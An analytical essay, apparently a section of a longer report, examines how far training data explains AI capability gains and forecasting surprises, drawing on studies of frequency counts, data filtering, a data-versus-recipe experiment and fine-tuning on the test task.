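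For ordinary web knowledge, then, a forecaster can get most of the useful information from counts in open data, without seeing the developer's data. Disclosing the developer's data would remove little of the forecast error, so undisclosed data would explain only a small share of the surprise. That share could be large where a developer has added material that is rare on the web, since counts from a substitute corpus are misleading there.

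The cipher results may reflect such a difference. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from C4, though they had no way to check. The shift of 13 is most common on forums, whereas the other two mostly appear in texts that explain ciphers, so a corpus with fewer forums would contain a smaller proportion of text with a shift of 13.

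### Comparing whole vocabularies

Counting each item is slow, and many benchmarks have no obvious item to count. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare the vocabulary of a whole corpus with that of a whole benchmark. Their measure is

mismatch = −Σ Q(w) × log P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, P(w) is its share of the corpus, and the sum covers every word in the benchmark. Suppose "photosynthesis" makes up 1% of a benchmark. With logarithms to base 2, it adds 0.20 to the mismatch if it is one word in a million of the corpus, and 0.13 if it is one in 10,000.

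The researchers used the same recipe to train models of 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on four corpora. Lower mismatch went with higher accuracy on all ten benchmarks in this comparison. C4 is older than FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and researchers generally consider it lower in quality, but the model trained on C4 did best on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. C4 also had the lowest mismatch with both tests.

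Only three corpora are available at the largest size, so there are few rankings to get right, and the corpora also differ in genre and filtering. These benchmarks count the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. A corpus written in a style similar to the benchmark's can therefore raise the score by making the right answers more probable, without improving the model's reasoning.

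Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, found evidence of this dependence on wording. Models benefited from test items that shared words with the pretraining data, mostly on tasks that involve using language rather than on tests of grammar. When the researchers changed the words of test items but kept the meaning, models did worse, though the drop was smaller on the grammar tests. Scores would not have dropped if the models had relied only on meaning. Part of a benchmark surprise may therefore come from familiar phrasing, and a forecaster could check for this with a list of word frequencies, which a developer could publish without releasing the training text.

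### Predicting words and having an ability

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied more than 1,400 saved copies of models at different stages of training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the probability that a model gives to each word in ordinary sentences. They used how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the surrounding words. At best, these three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model, and 98% is the highest figure in this literature.

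The 98% figure is not the share of language models' abilities that simple counts explain. In the sentence "The square root of 1,764 is 42", phrase counts can predict "root" after "square" and "of" after "root", but the last word requires arithmetic. A model could follow the three measures on every word except the last and be unable to calculate anything. Most words in a text are as easy to predict as "of", so an average over all words is little evidence about the few that decide whether an answer is right.

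The 98% is also a peak from early in training. The fit then declined, most sharply in the largest models, though the three measures still explained at least half the variance. At that stage, the largest models were already beating the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models begin to perform well on such tasks only after the period in which word counts describe them best.

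Frequency in training data can also affect a model's answers within a single ability. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million times in the training data of OLMo-2, a family of models whose parameters, data and training code are all public. A model that chooses the name it has seen more often will say France, although Brazil has about 15 times the area.

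When asked to compare countries by area, small models at first picked the country with the more common name. Later they tended to pick whichever country came first or last in the question, and finally they learned to compare the areas if the researchers had added enough examples of the task to the training data. The phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, although some models skipped a phase on some tasks. At the end of training, small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

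Choosing the more famous name is a reasonable guess, since larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). But a model that guesses this way can score above chance on country sizes without having learned any, and counts can predict its answers almost perfectly even though it lacks the ability being tested. A good fit between counts and accuracy therefore needs a further test, such as questions in which the less common name is correct.

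### Procedures that a search misses

The biggest weakness of counting is that a model can learn to solve a problem from documents that don't mention it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It estimated which documents in a 2.5-billion-token sample of their pretraining data had most influenced their answers to factual questions and to three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

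For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, as one would expect if a model learns where Dante was born from texts about Dante. For mathematics, a document that influenced the answer to one problem often had a similar influence on other problems of the same kind. Many of the most influential documents showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code.

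Suppose a model is asked for the slope of the line through the points (3, 7) and (5, 13). A search of its training data for those points may find nothing, but a short program in the data that calculates slopes would help with this pair and every other. The count for the problem would be zero even though the model had learned to solve it from the training data. Someone who saw the zero might conclude that the model had gone beyond its data, and would attribute too little of the surprise to data.

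This finding is compatible with the frequency effects in arithmetic. GPT-J may have learned a general procedure for multiplication and still carried it out less reliably on numbers it had seen less often. Counting how often the numbers occur detects this difference in reliability but not the general procedure.

To count procedures instead, researchers would have to recognise every document that demonstrates a method, whatever its subject or notation. Some of the useful material doesn't look like text about any subject. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that first trained on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms then learned language, code and mathematics better than models that hadn't. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different types of these sequences improved different reasoning skills.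 A search for mathematical terms would miss all of these sequences, so a developer who used them could surprise forecasters who had searched its entire corpus by topic.

### What counts predict well and badly

Counts predict knowledge of facts better than they predict other abilities. Facts come in separate items, a document usually has to state one for the model to learn it, and the relation between counts and knowledge holds across model families and corpora. Counting remains useful as models improve. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge persist even though larger models have improved average performance. Model design also matters for rare items. *LongTail-Swap*, a benchmark of rare words, tested 16 small language models and found that performance varied much more between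 designs on rare words than on common ones.

Counting also works well for formats and conventions, at least in models without reasoning training. GPT-4's skill at Pig Latin, a children's word game, depended on which ending the rules add to words that start with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of the "-way" version in the Pile and 8 of the "-hay" version. GPT-4 scored 42% with "-way" and 23% with "-hay", although the two endings differ by a single letter.

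Languages are a less certain case. More text in a language does help. In *Vorbeşti Româneşte?* (2024), further training on Romanian improved Meta's Llama 2 on four of six Romanian benchmarks. Scores fell on the other two, which test mathematics and general knowledge, perhaps because the Romanian text contained little of either. But the paper calls it "somewhat surprising" that Llama 3 and Google's Gemma handled Romanian well after training mainly on English. Much of what a model learns in English seems to carry over, so a forecaster going by the amount of Romanian text would have expected too little.

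Counts are least useful for reasoning, and they are useless for results that nobody has reached before. No training corpus contains a correct solution to any open problem, so the count is zero for every such problem, and forecasters cannot use it to predict which ones AI will solve first.

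## Changing the data to see whether the ability changes

Counts alone can't prove that data causes an ability. To test that, researchers train two models that differ only in their data and compare the results. They can either add material to the training set or remove it.

If adding material produces an ability, the model could already have learned it and lacked only the examples. That doesn't prove that other models with the ability learned it in the same way. Removing material tests how much a model depends on it, given everything else in the training set. If the ability survives, the model may have learned the same thing from what was left. Suppose a training set contains two textbooks, and either one is enough to teach trigonometry. The model would still learn trigonometry if one book were removed, but not if both were. Someone who tested the books one at a time would wrongly conclude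 that neither mattered.

The comparison is fair only if the rest of the training stays the same, including the number of tokens. Otherwise a model given extra text might improve because it trained for longer, so researchers usually swap one kind of text for another. They also have to pay for at least two training runs, so most of these experiments use small models.

### Adding a rare sentence pattern

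BLiMP is a benchmark of English grammar with 67 types of test item. Each item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. One type has pairs like "It's herself that Anna admires" and "It's herself that admires Anna", of which only the first is grammatical. Even large models do badly on this type. Meta's Llama-3 70B, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scores 49.6%.

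In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of web text. It scored 37.2% on these pairs. They then replaced 1% of the web text with documents that another language model had written to include the pattern. These documents contained about 3,000 example sentences. The model trained on this mixture scored 78.9%, with less than 1/500 of Llama-3 70B's parameters and 1/150,000 of its training text.

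A larger amount of ordinary text did not have this effect. The same small model scored 36.2% after training on 10 billion tokens of web text, a hundred times as many. Anyone who extrapolated from the quantity of data would have expected no improvement.

The researchers also trained a control model for which the 1% was synthetic text that didn't target the pattern. It scored 44.7%, so 7.5 points of the 41.7-point gain appeared without the targeted examples, and the other 34.2 points depended on them.

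About 30 example sentences, which together with the text around them made up 0.01% of the training tokens, were enough for the model to score 72.3%. The model went through its training data 20 times, so it saw each example repeatedly. A developer who disclosed its data composition to the nearest percentage point would leave out this material, and a forecaster who read the disclosure would still be surprised by the score.

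Not every type of item improved as much. Renduchintala and Bhatia tried nine types on which the original model scored below 50%, and scores rose on eight. Only four of those eight ended clearly above chance, and the other four finished between 41% and 52%. The ninth fell from 49.0% to 46.0%. More examples didn't always help. On one type, the score rose from 20.9% to 41.9% with the fewest examples, fell to 31.0% with ten times as many, and rose to 69.4% with the full 1%.

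The new sentences followed the same templates as the benchmark's, so some of the gain may come from preparing the model for that task. The researchers also did not test whether the method works on models with billions of parameters. Still, the experiment shows that a small amount of the right data can produce an ability that a large amount of general data does not.

### Removing a subject

Removal experiments have used larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about a sensitive area of biology. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, mostly by searching for keywords. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, replacing the removed text with other text.

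The filtered models knew far less about the removed subject and did about as well as the unfiltered models on everything else. On one of the two tests of the subject, they scored no better than chance. The other test was multiple choice, which makes it harder to tell how much a model knows. A model could score 46% on the original version by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

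A model can also have knowledge that doesn't show in its answers. To check for this, the researchers trained the models further on unrelated Wikipedia text. Models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it soon recovered the knowledge. The models trained on filtered data did not, which suggests they had never learned it.

However, the filtered models could still answer questions about the subject when given a passage that contained the answer. They needed the missing data to learn the facts, but not to learn how to read a passage and use it. A forecaster who knew that a developer had filtered out a subject could therefore predict that the model would do poorly from memory and still be surprised by what it does with a search engine.

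Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of removal changes with scale. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on a collection of educational web pages from which they had removed medical content, either by dropping whole documents or by hiding only the medical tokens.

They measured the loss of ability by how little training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model would need about one thirtieth of the compute to match document filtering and less than one 7,000th to match token filtering. The largest models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

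The difference between one thirtieth and one 7,000th suggests that models learn a lot of medicine from remarks in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford mention an earlier example. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A disclosure that listed the training data by type of document would show hardly any French.

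The compute penalty also grew with model size under both kinds of filtering. A larger model makes better use of medical text, so it loses more when the text is missing. If this continues at the scale of commercial models, small experiments will underestimate how much a specialised dataset contributes to a large model's knowledge. But the effect may be unusually large in medicine, since much of the subject consists of facts that a model can't work out from other subjects.

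### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking material

Companies seldom publish what happens when they remove data from a leading model, but the Chinese developer Moonshot did so in October 2026. It had found that its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks among the RL environments. Moonshot removed both to limit misuse, but kept its general programming tasks.

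Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports three scores on Moonshot's own hacking test. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material solved 90.5%, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. We can use these to calculate the removed material's share of the gain:

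total gain = 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points

loss from removal = 90.5 − 81 = 9.5 points

share of the gain = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 17%

Data may explain much more than 17% of the improvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3 with much more post-training compute, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. Many of these tasks involve programming, and a model needs to understand programs to find flaws in them. The other 47.7 points, or 83% of the improvement, may therefore owe a great deal to data that Moonshot kept. Some of them may also come from the additional training or better methods, and outsiders cannot separate these contributions.

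The security material itself could have contributed more than 9.5 points. K3.1 Pro started from K3's parameters, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its own pretraining. Programming tasks can also teach some of the same skills, as with the two trigonometry textbooks, and the filter may have missed short passages about security in other documents. Moonshot has not published how much material it removed.

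The percentage scale makes the loss look smaller as well. Going from 90.5% to 81% doubles the share of tasks that the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. A common adjustment is to convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The three scores become −0.69, 2.25 and 1.45. The loss from removal is then 0.80 out of a total gain of 2.95, or 27% instead of 17%. The share depends on how one measures the gain, so neither figure is the correct one.

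Neither figure measures the share of a capability surprise that is explained, because that share compares forecast errors, not scores. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, although the security tasks came fairly close to doing so. If even Moonshot had to investigate where the skill came from, a list of the datasets might not have helped outsiders much.

The one firm conclusion from the experiment is that special hacking data does not explain the whole improvement. The released model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3 after Moonshot had removed the material it considered most relevant.

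### Crossing seven model recipes with seven datasets

Each of these experiments concerns a single ability. To measure data's contribution to AI progress in general, researchers need to vary the data and the training method separately. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published such an experiment, done with J. Han, covering pretraining from 2019 to 2025.

For each of the seven years from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe is the model's design and training settings, such as the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets range from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection of pages that a trained classifier selected as useful. Combining every recipe with every dataset gives 49 kinds of model.

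Patel and Han trained models at five levels of compute, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each level they tried different model sizes and used the one with the lowest loss, since a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Every model had the same tokenizer and was trained on passages of the same length. They also tuned the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, because a bad rate can make a good recipe look poor.

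They couldn't compare the models by loss, because each dataset has its own loss, and some text is simply easier to predict. Instead they used a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

multiplier = compute the old version needs / compute the new version needs for the same score

A multiplier of 4 means the new version reaches the same score with a quarter of the compute. The results for 2019 to 2025 were as follows.

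| Change | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Newer model recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 1.87× | about 44× |
| Both, as measured | 1.57× | about 15× |

The two effects multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms. Since ln 12.0 is 2.48 and ln 3.7 is 1.31, data's share is 2.48 / (2.48 + 1.31), or about 66%.

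That calculation assumes that the two gains multiply to about 44, but changing both together gave only about 15. Each change seems to help much less once the other has been made. If both single gains start from the 2019 baseline, data's share of the combined gain depends on which change we count first. If we count data first, it accounts for a factor of 12, which leaves 15 / 12, or 1.25, for the model recipe, and data's share is 92%. If we count the recipe first, it accounts for 3.7, which leaves 15 / 3.7, or about 4.1, for data, and data's share is 52%. The 66% lies between these figures. Data contributes at least half in either order, but the experiment doesn't support a more precise share.

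Patel and Han also report that the effects of data and recipe are mostly independent, because at one level of compute, a fixed effect for each dataset plus one for each recipe accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. This is compatible with the shortfall in the multipliers. Scores don't rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so effects that add in benchmark points need not multiply in compute. Patel and Han trained only one model for each combination of dataset and recipe at that level, so some of the other 12% is random variation between runs.

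### What the experiment leaves out

The largest training runs in the experiment used 10^19 FLOP. The typical budget of a notable model in 2023 was about 1,300 times as large, going by the figure of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP used in a study of algorithmic progress. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times, which tends to work worse than using more text of lower average quality.

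Model improvements may matter more at large scale. Many of them keep training stable or spread the work over more chips. These save little compute in a small run, but a very large run might fail completely without them, and a compute multiplier can't measure that benefit.

The choice of benchmarks probably inflates the measured effect of data. The Pile was newer than OpenWebText and much more varied, with medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, yet it did worse. Most of that material is little help with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile might have counted as progress if the benchmarks had tested law or programming. Some of the measured improvement in data therefore reflects a closer resemblance to these ten tests, much as C4 did best on the common-sense benchmarks whose vocabulary it matched.

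Two of the multipliers, for the Pile and for the GPT-NeoX recipe, come from extending the curves beyond the measured results. This makes the year-by-year path less reliable but doesn't affect the six-year totals, which compare GPT-2 with OLMo-2 and OpenWebText with UltraFineWeb. A bigger problem for the totals is that Patel and Han could test only a limited range of training settings, so the uncertainty in the recipe's gain is larger than their error bars indicate.

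For capability surprises, the experiment's most important omission is private data. Every dataset is public, and most are selections from Common Crawl. Patel and Han did not test purchased archives, answers written by paid experts, synthetic data or reinforcement learning, which are the parts of training that outsiders know least about. The experiment establishes that better selection of public text can improve a model as much as adding a lot of compute. This makes it plausible that hidden data matters, but the experiment can't show how much.

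### The dispute over data and algorithms

Before Patel and Han ran their experiment, Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested a smaller version of it and predicted that data would account for most of the gains. Epoch AI considers Millidge's argument the best case that most "algorithmic progress" is really progress in data.

Part of the case is that Alibaba's Qwen3 models are far more capable than Meta's older Llama 2 models, despite having a very similar design and training method. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because training on the extra data also took more compute.

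Millidge also points to what AI companies spend on specialists who write questions and worked answers. Epoch AI puts the revenue of one supplier, Surge AI, at over $1 billion in August 2025. Companies presumably believe the data is worth the money, but we can't tell from their spending how much it improves their models.

Synthetic data is a plausible way for training data to explain rapid progress. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Such gains could make progress look very fast to anyone who counted only the final model's compute. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found rapid progress, so Epoch AI isn't convinced that data can explain all of it.

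Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer another explanation. They started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed without each. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Patel and Han's combined gain was also smaller than the product of their separate gains.

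If small improvements can't add up to 22,000×, some improvements must help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues identified two. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other is a change in how developers use additional compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of it into bigger models, but later work on the Chinchilla model found that developers should increase model size and data equally.

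Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 2023 budgets and accounted for a gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the two changes. But the Transformers they trained had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that some of the projections go five orders of magnitude beyond the compute used in the experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with datasets and left data out of the total, so the 88% also isn't evidence that data is unimportant. They considered published estimates of data's contribution too uncertain to include. One large comparison had found most older web datasets within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, and claimed a tenfold gain for a newer one, DCLM. Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360× is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× they set out to explain. Even if better data filled the whole gap, it would account for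 only 19% of the 22,000× on a logarithmic scale.

Patel and Han's experiment mostly measures different things, so its 52% to 92% conflicts with this result less than it seems to. They started with GPT-2, a Transformer from 2019, and so missed the largest change in design, the introduction of Transformers in 2017. They also chose the best model size for every recipe at every level of compute, which gave even the 2019 recipe the benefit of the Chinchilla finding. Their experiment therefore leaves out both of the big algorithmic gains found by Gundlach and colleagues, whose own study doesn't cover data.

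The studies suggest that a few changes in algorithms produced most of the efficiency gains until the early 2020s, and that data was probably the larger source of gains among models that already had those changes. Epoch AI also gives a reason to think data has mattered recently, because capabilities improved over the year before its analysis without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than algorithms that work better at large scale, since those algorithms need more compute to show their advantage.

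### Progress from data and surprise from data

Data could be responsible for most AI progress without explaining most capability surprises. A forecaster who extends a trend in benchmark scores includes the usual yearly improvement in data without knowing anything about the datasets. Data causes a surprise only when it improves faster or more slowly than usual.

In a hypothetical example, data has been improving by 1.5× a year, the rate in Patel and Han's experiment. One developer then assembles a collection that improves its data 3× in a year. The trend already includes a factor of 1.5, so the surprise comes from the remaining factor of 2, which on a log scale is 63% of the year's gain from data. If the developer's data had improved by only 1.5×, the gain from data would have been entirely hidden from outsiders but would not have surprised anyone who followed the trend.

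Gains from compute are easier to forecast than gains from data. If an algorithm works better at large scale, a forecaster with a rough idea of the next training budget can estimate the gain. In the grammar experiment, by contrast, about 30 sentences raised a score by 35 points. Large surprises from data are therefore most likely on narrow abilities with few examples in ordinary text, where a small private collection can make a big difference.

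## Giving every model the same task preparation

Outsiders can't remove a developer's private training material from a model and retrain it, but they can train every model on similar material before testing it. They don't need to see any developer's data to do this. Suppose model X beats model Y on a benchmark only because X's developer prepared it for that kind of question. X's lead should disappear once both models have been trained on the same examples. If X is better for some other reason, it should stay ahead.

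Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave 56 base models the same extra practice by fine-tuning them, which means training them briefly on chosen examples. Base models have gone through pretraining but not post-training, and these ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

The researchers divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that could prepare a model for benchmarks. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data (requests with sample answers) in pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of its pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on benchmark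 results. Moving the cutoff two months earlier or later gave similar results.

Training compute also affects scores, so the researchers estimated it for each model as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

Here A is the model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. The term c_e is the logarithm of the compute at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

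With invented values of 0.15 for α and 22 for c_e, and logarithms to base 10, an older model trained with 10^23 FLOP would score 25% + 15% = 40% on a four-option test. If θ were 0.07, a newer model with the same compute would score 47%.

The actual lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on the mathematics benchmark GSM-8K. Someone who fitted the curve to the older models would have underestimated the newer models' scores by roughly these amounts, even knowing their compute.

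Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks (30 million tokens). For GSM-8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math (200 million tokens). They trained each model on the examples three times.

After every model received the same task preparation, the difference between newer and older models was half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap had shrunk by 93% on MMLU and 97% on GSM-8K, mostly because the older models improved. Many of them had scored no better than guessing before the preparation and made double-digit gains. The newer models improved little, which suggests that they had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

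### Producing the gap on purpose

Newer models differ from older ones in more than their data, so the researchers also tried to recreate the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of the larger pre-November models on the same examples. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM-8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. This makes sense if some of the newer models had received little preparation. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

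A classifier trained to tell newer models from older ones using only compute and score was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores and 73.9% with GSM-8K scores. After the older models were trained on 64,000 examples, accuracy fell to about 52%, barely better than chance.

We can use these results to roughly estimate the share explained. Suppose a forecaster knew a new model's compute and knew that its developer had prepared it for multiple-choice questions, but not how thoroughly. By adding 8.6 points to the compute-based forecast for MMLU, the forecaster would have overestimated the newer models' scores by 1.3 points on average, instead of underestimating them by 7.3. That would explain 82% of the average error (1 − 1.3/7.3). The same calculation for GSM-8K gives 83% (1 − 3.2/19.1). Both figures overstate the share because they ignore errors on individual models that cancel out in the average,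 and because they assume that the forecaster already had the results of this experiment.

### Why contamination is a weaker explanation

If contamination had given the newer models their lead, they should have kept much of it after the models practiced on other questions, because that practice would not have given the older models the leaked answers.

A stronger test changes the format of the questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model sees the question without the options, and its answer is the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this format, the newer models were only 0.1 points ahead on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. The researchers then rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, which lists the options and asks for a letter. The gaps grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points, and giving all the models the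 same fine-tuning reduced them to 1.4 and 0.9.

Conversely, when the researchers gave MMLU in the cloze format, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to 0.8. The newer models were apparently better at picking a letter but didn't know much more than the older ones.

A model can recall a fact in one format long before it can use it in every format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked the same facts through one model's pretraining. The model could generally complete a sentence with the right fact after 70,000 training steps, but it couldn't choose the fact from a list until 99,000. Judging whether a statement of the fact was true came only in a later stage of pretraining.

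Task preparation can also be hard to detect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking web documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples and training on the best matches. Even the top documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest example, where 1 is the closest possible match, so a search for leaked questions would probably miss them.

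### Benchmarks where a gap remained

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the models on five harder benchmarks, using the same two fine-tuning sets.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Lead of newer models | Difference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
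| MMLU Pro | A harder MMLU with ten options | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in MATH | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

Results on GPQA and MuSR are further evidence against contamination as the explanation for newer models' lead. The people who run the leaderboard that uses these benchmarks thought both were uncontaminated, because access to GPQA's questions is restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still led on both until older models were given the same task preparation.

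Fine-tuning removed only 33% of the lead on MMLU Pro and 19% on MATH Level 5. The practice questions may not have been similar enough to the tests. Most had four options, so they gave models little practice at choosing among the ten in MMLU Pro. On a four-option version of MMLU Pro, fine-tuning cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The researchers did not run a similar check on MATH Level 5, where the newer models may have been better at hard mathematics.

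### How preparation makes emergence fade

All-or-nothing scoring can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly as models grow, but MMLU scores still jump under the Brier score, which gives partial credit.

After fine-tuning, scores begin to rise in smaller models. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP before fine-tuning and at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, 23 times less compute, after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. A linear fit of accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variance before fine-tuning and 95% after it. On GSM-8K, fine-tuning on 320,000 examples reduced the compute at which scores began to rise by a factor of 17.

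The small models scored at chance before fine-tuning but could do much more after a little training. Their scores after fine-tuning show a trend that forecasters can extrapolate.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this effect into a forecasting method. They took saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, nearly all of which scored close to chance, and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. They then fitted

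E(D) = k · (log D)^a + c

where D is the number of examples, E is the pretraining loss at which models begin to beat chance, and k, a and c are constants. With more examples, weaker models (those with a higher loss) can succeed. Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss that a model must reach to succeed without any fine-tuning.

The method predicted when progress would start on MMLU and GSM-8K using models with about a quarter of the compute needed for that progress, and on CommonsenseQA and CoLA using models with about half. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated over a factor of 1,000 in compute, but on problems that its small models could sometimes solve.

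Snell and colleagues also used the method to detect a difference in data. The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, they correctly predicted that version 2 would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss, and so earlier in training. An outsider could make this kind of prediction for any model with public intermediate checkpoints, even without seeing the training text. They also predicted that Llama 2 would need about 325 billion parameters to make progress on the programming benchmark APPS, but this remains untested because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

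### Whether the preparation taught a real ability

Equal fine-tuning can show that the older models would have matched the newer ones with more task data, but not that the newer models had learned only exam technique. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics, and the newer models may have learned theirs in the same way. Undisclosed training data would then explain their lead on GSM-8K, even though their mathematical ability was real. The cloze results are good evidence of exam technique on MMLU, but the researchers had no equivalent test for GSM-8K.

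Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from fine-tuning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched o1-preview's reasoning performance after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. It argues that the model learned to reason in pretraining and that the examples only taught it to write its reasoning out. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up learning a new one.

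Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that early data can give a model a lasting ability. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, they trained models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens each. They trained one model only on general text, mathematics and code. For the others, worked reasoning examples made up 20% of the mix. They then fine-tuned all the models on reasoning examples. If early exposure had only made the others familiar with the tasks, the first model should have caught up. It did not, even with more fine-tuning data, and after reinforcement learning the others led by 19% on difficult benchmarks.

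*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) cites further related work, including a finding that mathematical data in mid-training makes later reinforcement learning more effective.

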